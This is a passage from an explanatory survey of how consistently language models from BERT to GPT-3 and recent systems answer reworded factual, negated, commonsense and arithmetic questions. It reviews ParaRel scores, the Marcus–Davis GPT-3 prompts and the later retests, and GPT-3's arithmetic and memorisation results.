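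With *n* patterns for a fact, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of patterns. Consistency is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice, averaged over the facts in each relation and then over the relations. Here is an invented example with four patterns:

| Pattern | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The Halden Museum is located in ___ | Oslo |
| 2. The Halden Museum can be found in ___ | Oslo |
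| 3. The Halden Museum stands in ___ | Bergen |
| 4. The Halden Museum is situated in ___ | Oslo |

The four answers form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. The answers match in three of these pairs (1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 4), so the model's consistency is 50%, even though three of its four answers are the same. In general, if one answer out of *n* differs from the rest and the others all match, consistency is (*n* − 2)/*n*, or 80% with ten patterns. A consistency of 60% is therefore bad, but it doesn't mean that 40% of the answers differed from the most common one.

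| | Accuracy (one standard wording) | Consistency | Right on every wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

The last row shows a dummy model that gives the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject. If the most common birthplace in the data is London, it answers "London" for everyone. Because its answer for a relation never changes, it never contradicts itself and gets a perfect score for consistency. The last column is therefore more useful. By that measure, BERT-large was only 6.4 points better than the dummy.

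Real models can also score well on consistency by repeating a wrong answer. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, translated ParaRel into 45 other languages and tested a multilingual version of BERT. With the final full stops removed, the model was almost as consistent in Japanese (52%) as in English (53%), partly because it kept giving the same common wrong word. Its accuracy was only 15% in Japanese, compared with 35% in English. It was less consistent in most other languages than in English. Removing the full stops raised its consistency in simplified Chinese from 46% to 51%.

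BERT-large's answers in English were sometimes inconsistent and sometimes consistently wrong. It correctly placed the birth of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, in Amsterdam, but answered "Madagascar" when the wording was "is native to" and "Luxembourg" when it was "is a ___-born person". Depending on the wording, it named Microsoft, Google or Sony as the maker of Apple's iCloud. For Yahoo! Messenger it gave the same wrong answer, "Microsoft", every time, even though the right answer is in the question.

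Some of this inconsistency probably came from guessing. If a model hasn't learned who made a product, a slight change in wording may change its answer. BERT-large's consistency was 48.1% on facts it never got right and 65.2% on facts it got right with at least one wording. But 65.2% is still far from 100%, so BERT could often retrieve a fact with one wording and not with another. Consistency also varied by relation, and was 92% for capital cities but 44% for who owns what.

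Elazar and colleagues then tried to train the inconsistency away. For each fact, they compared the probabilities that BERT assigned to the possible answers under every pair of wordings and penalised it for any difference. They added this penalty, *L_c*, to the usual one for filling blanks wrongly, *L_MLM*:

L = λ L_c + L_MLM

The constant λ sets how much consistency counts. After training on only three relations, the smaller BERT improved on 25 others. Its consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts it got right on every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Training for consistency alone, without the ordinary blank-filling penalty, pushed BERT towards the dummy model's solution. Consistency rose to 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%, which is worse than the dummy model.

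ParaRel has flaws, and some make models look less consistent than they are. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) noticed in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* that the possible birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland. A model that answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another has not contradicted itself, but ParaRel counts the answers as inconsistent. Some patterns also produce odd English, such as "died at Edinburgh", and all the models that Hagström and colleagues tested were less consistent on those. Other items are too easy because the question contains the answer, as with "Nokia N9". These problems affect the exact percentages, but they don't explain why BERT would connect a Dutch statesman with Madagascar.

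### The choice and order of examples

GPT-3's answers also varied with the solved examples in its prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review to label. They tried different sets of four reviews and every order of each set. With the same new reviews to label, changing only the order of the examples could move the accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

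Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to three biases. GPT-3 tended to favour the answers that were most common in the prompt, the answers nearest the prompt's end, and words that were common in its training text. An example's position could outweigh the number of examples on the other side. When the prompt gave three positive reviews followed by one negative, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the new reviews negative. In a test of factual knowledge, 50.2% of its answers copied one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have.

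They also found a simple correction, which starts by replacing the new review with "N/A", a neutral input. With one pair of examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, so the prompt was biasing its answers toward positive. The correction divides each answer's probability by the probability it got for "N/A". If GPT-3 then gives a real review a 60% probability of being positive, the corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 ≈ 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 ≈ 1.05 for negative, so the label changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, depending on the task and model.

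With one prompt, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive. But when Zhao and colleagues required a probability of 68% instead of 50% before counting a review as positive, its accuracy was 94%. GPT-3 could tell positive reviews from negative ones, but the prompt had shifted its answers towards positive. A researcher who uses a single fixed prompt could easily mistake such a shift for a lack of ability. Adding more examples to the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. Accuracy still varied a lot with 16 examples, and it could also vary a lot in larger versions of GPT-3.

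### What scale changed

Hagström and colleagues removed ambiguous duplicates from ParaRel and used it to test newer models, including LLaMA (a 2023 family of models from Meta) and Atlas (which retrieves Wikipedia passages before answering).

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Consistency | Right on every wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 67% | 67% | 36% |
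| LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-large | 880 million | 81% | 77% | 47% |

The largest LLaMA, which has about 190 times as many parameters as BERT-large, was 27 points more accurate but only 11 points more consistent. Within the LLaMA family, each doubling in size added only about one point of consistency. Retrieval helped more than size did, but Atlas, which could retrieve text about the facts from Wikipedia, still gave the right answer on every wording for fewer than half of them.

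Size alone seems to have helped even less with negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Thinh Truong and colleagues tested GPT-3 and other models on six sets of negated sentences. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. The only exceptions were instruction-tuned models, such as InstructGPT.

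### Where things stand

Models still have difficulty with negation in 2026. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) turned ordinary questions into negated ones such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The study counted only cases where a model had answered the original question correctly, so repeating the answer was always a mistake. This avoids the ambiguity in Kassner and Schütze's overlap measure.

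The eight models repeated their original answers in between 37% and 71% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Both companies have since released stronger models. When the models did change their answers, they nearly always picked something of the right type, such as another city. They were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident of it, even though knowing that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to avoid.

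Yoon and colleagues also looked inside some of the open models, and their findings point to a weakness in processing the "not" when a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" A helpful reader might give the same answer, but by taking the "not" for a slip in a strange question. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the "not" reduces the influence of the words that lead to the original answer and boosts a few stock alternatives, such as "Paris" for capital cities. In one component of the network, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated itself. Artificially strengthening such effects changed the answer in about 42% of the failed cases.

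Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attribute the failures more to shortcuts in the network's later layers, which override parts that handle negation correctly. Switching them off greatly improved the models' accuracy. On either account, the "not" affects the models' internal processing, but they may still give the old answer. BERT's predictions for robins gave much less sign that the "not" had any effect. Training can also help. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma to move further from its original answer the more confident it had been in that answer. On five sets of questions not used in training, the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%.

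The best current models are far more consistent than BERT on easy questions in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short questions, many with pictures. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. The variants may have different answers, so a model can't succeed by always giving the same one. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, they averaged 86%.

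The stricter measure estimates how likely a model is to get 16 answers right, four for each of the four versions of a question. Kelly and colleagues put each version to a model six times, calculated the chance that four of the six answers, picked at random, would all be correct, and multiplied the chances for the four versions. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers, its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. But for the version with the mistake, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers contain no error, so the score for all four versions together is 33%. This is why Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

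If errors were spread at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. In most of the families where one of the top 12 models made a mistake, it got three of the four versions right on every try. As with BERT and Adriaan Pauw, a model that fails on one version of a question can often answer another correctly.

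Kelly and colleagues chose original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on a random set of easy questions. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants. Most of the models' remaining errors had little to do with language, because 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects. On the families without pictures, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. But in 8% of the wrong answers, a model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed, such as an altered condition in a well-known riddle.

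## GPT-2 and GPT-3 on everyday situations

BERT's contradictions appeared in the single words it filled in, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 could continue a whole story, so a tester could describe an ordinary situation, stop partway and check whether the continuation fit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 this way in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. One prompt described two trophies on a table, added a third and broke off at "the total number is". GPT-2 continued with "is five trophies". When another prompt described four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 gave the total as 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". In a third prompt, the narrator left some keys in a pub and went home, and GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere".

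All three continuations start with the right kind of phrase, a number after "the total number is" and a place after "my keys are now". Marcus found the same pattern with languages. GPT-2 wrote that someone who grew up in Athens speaks fluent Greek, but it gave Creole for Mykonos, a Greek island. In three continuations of one prompt, a man from Delphi spoke Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". GPT-2 also got simple deductions wrong. Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, it once concluded that Peter obviously had no love for her. Marcus attributed these errors to GPT-2 predicting what sort of word comes next without working out what has happened in the story.

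GPT-2 started with almost no built-in knowledge of language or the world, so Marcus treated it as a test of the idea, which goes back to John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. Marcus concluded from these examples that the test had "so far" failed. A few dozen prompts can't support such a broad conclusion. They show that GPT-2 couldn't reliably count three trophies, but a larger network might have done better. Marcus also reported that GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark, but the article doesn't describe the questions.

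### 157 runs of GPT-3

GPT-3, more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, followed four months later. In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review, that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as its predecessor. OpenAI had not given them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who did have access, ran their prompts. The article printed six examples, and Marcus and Davis put the full list of 157 runs online.

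The list has about 80 different prompts. Summers-Stay ran nearly all of them twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7. In the runs at 0.7, two further settings ruled out very unlikely words and discouraged repetition. Marcus and Davis graded 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as "flawed", which meant nearly correct or barely possible. They did not report the results for each temperature, but anyone can count them from the list:

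| Temperature | Runs | Successes | Failures | Flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82 | 48 (59%) | 29 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 23 (31%) | 41 | 11 |
| Both | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 | 16 |

GPT-3 did nearly twice as well at temperature 0 as at 0.7. The added randomness at 0.7 may explain why many of the failures there start sensibly and then stray from the story. In one, a baker moves a sack of potatoes to reach the flour, as the story requires, but the text then turns to a theft of butter.

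### What went wrong in the stories

The story about grape juice, which ended with "You are now dead", was one of four. In each, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of something to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it.

| What went into the glass | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bleach | The drinker is in the hospital | The drinker takes another gulp, and it tastes OK |
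| Suntan lotion | The drinker is in the hospital | It tastes "kind of funny" |
| Lubricant | The drinker is in a hospital bed | The first sip is OK |
| Grape juice | The drinker is dead | It tastes "a little funny", and a brother catches the drinker |

Marcus and Davis graded the first three continuations at temperature 0 as successes and the last as a failure. But GPT-3 continued the story in much the same way each time, so the three successes are weak evidence that it had learned that bleach is dangerous. At temperature 0.7, nobody comes to obvious harm, even from the bleach. GPT-3's continuations seem to have depended on the mood of the story and very little on the ingredient. BERT's high scores on the "entailment" items in HANS had the same weakness.

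In the grape juice story, GPT-3 missed the short inference that grape juice is a drink, so mixing it with another juice is safe. Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because similar words often follow phrases like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it." This explanation is plausible, but they didn't check it against the training text.

In another prompt, the reader wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is too wide for the doorway. The prompt breaks off just before the solution. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had the reader remove the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. People do sometimes take a door off its hinges to gain a little width, but this plan would leave the bottom half in the way. Marcus and Davis also pointed out that a table saw is built into a work table, so it can't cut a door that is still standing.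 The simple solution is to tip the table on its side, because a table is narrower in one direction than in another.

At temperature 0.7, GPT-3 completed the same prompt successfully: "you will have to take it apart. This is a very difficult task." It could evidently produce a sensible plan for moving the table. At temperature 0, once it had written "remove the door", the rest of the story had to be about a door.

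The results for the two temperature settings were reversed on a prompt about lemonade. The narrator stirs a glass of it with a cigarette, and the prompt ends with "turned out to be a bad idea because". At temperature 0, the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass, a continuation Marcus and Davis accepted. At 0.7, the cigarette "kept falling on the floor", and then an unnamed man founds the Cremation Association of North America. The reason is poor because stirring a drink doesn't make a cigarette fall on the floor. Ash or the taste of tobacco would have explained why stirring was a bad idea.

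In the full list, GPT-3 put a closing quotation mark after "floor", which turned the story about the lemonade into a quotation in what looks like a profile of a businessman. The magazine's version has no quotation mark, so the change of subject looks a little more random than it was. The magazine also printed only one continuation of each prompt. For the prompts about the table and the cigarette, it printed the failed one, although the article linked to the full list.

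A story about two students tests an argument more directly. Anna has studied hard for a physics test, while Lucy has only glanced at the textbook the night before. The prompt ends with "Not surprisingly, therefore,". At temperature 0, the model writes that Lucy does worse than Anna, but at 0.7 it writes that Lucy gets a good grade without any trouble. The second ending is possible, but it doesn't follow from the facts, as "therefore" requires.

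### Choosing and grading the prompts

Marcus and Davis wrote that their totals were "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the list as a benchmark. They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game continued sensibly. They kept no record of the dropped prompts, so nobody knows whether the game failed on most of the prompts they tried or only a small fraction.

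This filter also makes the success rate hard to interpret. If the game and GPT-3 had always given the same continuations, every prompt on the list would have been a failure. The 71 successes therefore partly reflect how much the two systems differed. In *GPT 3*, Gwern Branwen (2020) gave some reasons they might differ. The game's developers appeared to have fine-tuned their model on adventure stories, and players couldn't control all of its settings. The first reply to a custom prompt always came from GPT-2, to stop people from using the game to access GPT-3 for free. If Marcus and Davis went by first replies, they were selecting prompts that GPT-2 had failed.

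Some of the gradings are also open to dispute. In one prompt, a diner has a bowl of cold tomato soup but no spoon, and tries to drink the soup "using your eyeglasses". GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbor to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because "No one in a restaurant asks their neighbor to share a spoon." That may be true, but the prompt already had the diner doing something people don't do in restaurants, and borrowing a spoon is a more practical way to eat soup than using eyeglasses.

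Marcus and Davis graded other answers too generously. One prompt describes an eight-year-old whose mother was in Barcelona at the birth, while the father was in Tokyo. GPT-3 wrote that the child was born in Barcelona and grew up in Tokyo, then contradicted itself with "You have never been to Barcelona". Marcus and Davis marked this as a success. They gave the same grade to a story about mailing a plate, in which GPT-3 called the box "too small" and then recommended a lot of packing material "to fill the empty space".

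Many of the disputes are about what GPT-3 was supposed to be doing. Marcus and Davis treated each prompt as a problem with sensible and foolish answers, whereas critics read the prompts as the openings of stories, which can take an odd turn and explain it later. For example, Marcus and Davis objected that the brother who catches someone drinking cranberry and grape juice had no reason to look concerned, but a story could supply the reason later. This defense works for the brother and for several abrupt changes of scene, but not for the half-sawn door.

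### What a failed prompt proves

Branwen also objected more generally that sampling text from a model "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model may fail because the prompt is unclear or contains too few examples, or because the temperature is too high for a question with one right answer. On this view, a model should be judged by whether any prompt gets the right answer. Branwen compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose, or out of boredom or fear, but can hardly do well on by accident. A tester who ignored this and reported a low score would be guilty of malpractice.

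Branwen also argued that a prompt carries unintended hints. Readers expect the details of a story to matter, so a prompt that mentions an absentminded mistake, a drink that "looks OK" and a blocked nose suggests that something is wrong with the drink. Branwen added that someone who received the same words in an unexplained email from a stranger might well take them for a joke or the start of a thriller.

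Marcus and Davis's own list contains good evidence that small details of a prompt affected GPT-3's answers. In one prompt, a court draws 60 potential jurors and releases 38. When the prompt accidentally ended with a blank space, GPT-3 gave a jury of twelve and then drifted off topic. Without the space, it correctly gave 22. A tester who saw only the first result might have concluded that GPT-3 could not subtract 38 from 60.

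A player of AI Dungeon tried to get better answers to some of Marcus's GPT-2 questions by writing a prompt that introduced the physicist Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers questions clearly and correctly. The simulated Hawking said that a falling anvil would crush a foot and that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle would be fatal, but he also said that three plates with one cookie each held eight cookies. The program then wrote the player's next line, which politely corrected the total to three, and the simulated Hawking agreed. The player concluded that GPT-3 had more knowledge than its answers showed.

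The correction shows that the model could give the right answer, but only after a wrong one. Another player reported needing 20 attempts before the model answered that four plates with two cookies each hold eight cookies. Small numbers are also easy to get right by chance.

Marcus and Davis had anticipated the objection about prompts in their MIT Technology Review article. They turned the grape juice story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, and GPT-3 correctly chose "This is a safe mixture." They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Someone who needs to ask whether a drink is safe doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell whether the prompt worked.

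This reply is convincing about reliability, which is what users care about, but it is a weaker answer to Branwen because a model might have an ability and use it erratically. Marcus and Davis also made the stronger claim that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more", which failures on some wordings can't establish.

But Branwen's rule has a problem of its own, because a right answer can come from luck. The multiple-choice question had two options, so a model that knew nothing about juice would get it right half the time. If a tester tries five wordings and such a model guesses independently each time, the chance of at least one right answer is

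1 − (1/2)^5 = 31/32 ≈ 97%

A single success therefore proves little when there are few possible answers and many attempts. Asking the same multiple-choice question about bleach would have been more informative. If the model had answered "safe" for grape juice and "dangerous" for bleach over several wordings, that would have shown it could tell them apart. Marcus and Davis did not report such a trial.

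Marcus and Davis were also cautious about one of GPT-3's successes. The prompt described a photograph of Gustav Klimt and Andy Warhol together, added that Klimt died in 1918 and Warhol was born in 1928, and ended with "So the photograph". At temperature 0, GPT-3 continued "is a fake". Marcus and Davis warned that GPT-3 might not have compared the dates at all, and suggested testing it on a systematic set of similar problems. Their list has one such problem, about a photograph of composers whose lives did overlap, and GPT-3 dated that picture to the 1920s without calling it a fake. Two prompts are very few, but the contrast between the answers is better evidence than either answer alone.

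The argument about context continued in 2022. The AI researcher Joscha Bach objected that it was unfair to test GPT-3 without first telling it what kind of text to produce, such as the answers of an AI that is always as correct as possible. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) tried some prompts with such instructions. In one, Davis told the model to answer logically and to point out illogical questions. When the user asked for advice on growing delphiniums, GPT-3 called the request illogical because the person asking was having trouble growing delphiniums.

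Another of Davis's examples partly supports both sides. Asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, GPT-3 answered "in approximately 9 months", apparently confusing revival with the birth of a calf. Asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, it answered no. GPT-3 could give the correct answer, but asking "when" was enough to produce a wrong one. Davis described the examples as somewhat cherry-picked for failure, so they don't show how often it made such errors.

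### Two retests in 2022

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave Marcus's old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 to show that larger models tend to avoid the mistakes of smaller ones (*My Bet*, Alexander 2022). Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one judges. Its correct answers included three trophies, four cookies, and Greek as the language spoken by people from Mykonos.

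The model still got the keys wrong, putting them "in my purse". Alexander thought the prompt partly caused the error. People who say "My keys are now" usually go on to name a new place, so a continuation that leaves the keys in the pub would sound odd. When Alexander asked directly where keys would be if someone left them on a table in a bar and went home, the model answered that they were on the table in the bar.

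Alexander then tried the six GPT-3 failures from the magazine and scored the new model at 4.5 out of 6. It correctly handled the prompts about the juice, the table, the cigarette and clothes at the dry cleaner's. It earned half a point for the prompt about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, because it said that this would normally be inappropriate but then suggested excuses. It continued with "He will like a bottom" when the prompt was about a present for a boy who already has a top, and got no points for that answer.

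The progress was smaller than it appears from this score, because the original GPT-3 had already handled the table and cigarette prompts well at one of its two settings in 2020. Only the responses to the juice and dry cleaner's prompts were clearly better than everything the original had written for them.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, raised a related objection. Alexander had retested only failures, so the results could show improvement but never decline. For example, a model that never changes and has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 prompts would fail about 50 of them in the first round. If a tester repeated only those 50, the model would get about 25 right, and half of its failures would seem to have disappeared. The tester would not see that about 25 of the earlier successes would now fail.

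Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set, without the duplicates, on text-davinci-002. They graded 40 of the 80 continuations as successes, 32 as failures and 8 as flawed. The share of successes rose from 45% to 50%, which they called a slight improvement. They agreed that the new model gave fewer bizarre answers and mostly stayed on topic.

Their comparison probably understates the improvement. They ran the new model only at temperature 0.7, but the 45% for 2020 combines both temperatures. The original GPT-3 succeeded only 31% of the time at 0.7, so it is fairer to compare 31% with 50%. This comparison is still inexact because some other settings differed and the two sets of prompts were not quite identical.

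The later grading also seems to have been stricter in places. In 2020, Marcus and Davis accepted a story in which a paper napkin disintegrates in lemonade and the narrator has to use "my fingers to get the sugar off my hands", but in 2022 they rejected one in which the napkin "fell apart and got all over my shirt". Longer answers also gave the new model more chances to make mistakes. In one story, Tessa wants a dog and meets a friend who has to give hers up because Katie, who lives with the friend, is allergic to it. The old model never had Tessa ask for the dog, and Davis and Marcus graded both of its attempts as flawed. The new model did better by having her adopt the dog at once, but then failed by adding that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since.

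Some results did get worse. In one prompt, a log starts with six frogs, loses two and gains three. GPT-3 correctly gave the total as "seven" in 2020, but the new model answered "5". The new model also no longer called the photograph of Klimt and Warhol a fake, and instead said it was "taken no earlier than 1928", ten years after Klimt's death. It now said that the child whose mother was in Barcelona was born in an airplane. These examples support Davis and Marcus's point that a later model may fail where an earlier one succeeded, but they can't show that the later model was worse at such problems. Summers-Stay ran the frog prompt only at temperature 0 in 2020, and Davis and Marcus took a single sample at 0.7 in 2022. Repeated runs might have given "7" most of the time.

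The new model's errors could also be more persuasive. Davis and Marcus ran the story about the two students twice, and both times Lucy, who had barely studied, got the better grade. In one run, the model justified this wrong ending with reasons that had no basis in the prompt, writing that she had "a better grasp of the material" and more effective study habits. The GPT-3 of 2020 would more likely have changed the subject.

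In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Alexander claimed only that none of Marcus's examples had identified something that such models could never do, and the retests bear this out for most of the examples. He did not claim that the retests proved GPT-3 intelligent, since a 1960s chatbot could also be upgraded to fix one particular complaint and remain a simple program.

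### The suspicion of hand-written answers

Alexander also tried a similar prompt alongside each of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts, to check that OpenAI had not added the right answers by hand. The economist Gary Smith had raised that suspicion in March 2022. In January, Smith had asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March, the model gave the same sensible warning twice. It also did better on Marcus and Davis's prompts about the table and the cigarette. Some answers to other questions improved from one day to the next.

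Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, and suspected they were rewriting the answers that had embarrassed the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company did not hire copywriters to edit generated answers, and Smith accepted that the suspicion was mistaken.

A simpler explanation for what Smith saw is that OpenAI had made the InstructGPT models the default between the two rounds of questions. These models had learned from the contractors' work and could apply it to questions that no contractor had seen. The changes from one day to the next probably came from randomness. Someone who repeatedly asked one of Smith's questions, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, got "A match" on one attempt and "either a match or a bat" on another.

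Alexander's similar prompts are further evidence that the answers were not hand-written, although the post doesn't list those prompts. OpenAI has not published its training data, so neither the prompts nor the company's denial can rule out that the data contained questions much like Marcus's.

### Published prompts and newer models

When a model made after 2022 gets the old prompts right, it may be reasoning about the situation or repeating an answer from its training text. Marcus and Davis's full list has been on a public web page since August 2020, with comments explaining what is wrong with each failure. Alexander's post and the 2022 rerun added good continuations for many of the same stories. A model trained on these pages may have learned from them that grape juice is harmless in cranberry juice and that the table needs to go through the door sideways.

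New questions are therefore better evidence. The best models scored highly on the easy questions of Kelly and colleagues, which suggests that blunders like GPT-3's have become rare in leading models. But some of the remaining errors came from missing a changed detail in a familiar question, a mistake that memorised prompts would encourage. The four juice stories of 2020 can be used to check for this mistake. A model that has only memorised that the drinker survives the grape juice might also say that the drinker survives a glass with a large dose of bleach.

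## GPT-3 on arithmetic and word problems

GPT-3's arithmetic was easier to judge than its stories, because a sum has one right answer, while readers could disagree about whether a story was foolish or merely odd. Arithmetic problems are also easy to make longer. The method for adding three-digit numbers also works for five-digit numbers, so a steep drop in a model's accuracy on longer sums would suggest that it hasn't fully learned the method.

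Brown and colleagues ran such a test in the paper that introduced GPT-3. They set ten tasks of 2,000 random problems each, with questions such as "What is 24 times 42?", and accepted only exact answers. The table shows how often the full-size model was right.

| Task | No solved examples | One example | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0% | 86.4% | 98.9% |
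| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 78.7% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5% | 14.0% | 26.8% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8% | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| Three single digits, such as 6 + (4 × 8) | 9.8% | 14.3% | 21.3% |

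With several solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 made almost no mistakes in two-digit addition, but it got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right. The examples raised its accuracy on three-digit addition from 34.2% to 80.4%. A few solved sums can hardly teach a network to add, so they probably helped GPT-3 mainly to recognise the task.

Accuracy also depended on model size. The second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time and scored below 10% on the other arithmetic tasks.

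### Memory or method?

A model can do two-digit addition without learning a method for adding. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a network with 175 billion parameters could plausibly have memorised all their sums. With numbers from 0 to 999 there are a million pairs, and most of them probably never appear together as a sum in ordinary text.

Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorized its answers by searching its training data for their three-digit problems, written either with symbols or with words such as "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had solved about 1,600 of the additions and nearly 1,900 of the subtractions, so it could have copied only a tiny share of its answers from those matches. The search would have missed sums in other formats, such as a printed table, but it would have to have missed a great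 many to change the result.

GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, a mistake that turns 478 + 356 into 724 instead of 834. Brown and colleagues took this as a further sign that the model was attempting the calculation, since a faulty memory of a table would be unlikely to produce that error. But a model that had only part of the method, and added memorised single-digit sums column by column without carrying, would make the same mistake. Brown and colleagues didn't count these errors, so it is hard to know what share of the wrong answers they account for.

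The drop in accuracy for longer numbers is also hard to reconcile with a complete method. Suppose GPT-3 had worked column by column and got each column right with the same probability *p*. Its accuracy on sums with *n* digits would then be

accuracy = pⁿ

Whatever method GPT-3 used on three-digit numbers mostly failed on longer ones. Its 80.4% accuracy on three digits implies that it got each digit right about 93% of the time, if errors were independent. At that rate it would have scored about 75% on four digits and 70% on five, but it scored 25.5% and 9.3%.

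Part of the drop may come from how GPT-3 reads and writes numbers. Its tokens often cover several characters, so the tokens of a long number may not line up with its columns. It also has to write the leftmost part of the answer first, even though carrying runs from right to left. For example, 2,748 + 1,251 is 3,999, but 2,748 + 1,252 is 4,000. Changing the last digit of the question can change the first digit of the answer, so a model that answers directly has to work out all the carrying before it writes anything.

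In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues looked for subtler signs of memorization. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so they used GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI that was trained on 800 gigabytes of public text. They counted how often each number appears in that text, then had GPT-J multiply 100 common numbers by every number from 1 to 50. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy for these two numbers differed by more than 20 percentage points.

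To measure the pattern as a whole, they compared the most and least frequent tenth of the numbers:

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the numbers most frequent in the training data than for the rarest. On addition, it got 88.2% right, and the gap was 16.8 points. Because accuracy varied widely with the frequency of even a single number in the question, Razeghi and colleagues argued that searching the training data for complete sums, as the GPT-3 paper did, is not enough to rule out an influence of that data.

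They did not claim that frequency caused these differences. An obvious alternative explanation is that the most frequent numbers probably include small and round ones, which are easier to multiply by any method. Each tenth of the 100 numbers contains only ten, so a few easy ones such as 1, 2 and 10 could account for a good part of the gap. This objection applies less to the comparison of 23 with 24, but that is only one pair. Nobody outside OpenAI could count the numbers in GPT-3's training text, so the result applies to GPT-3 only by analogy.

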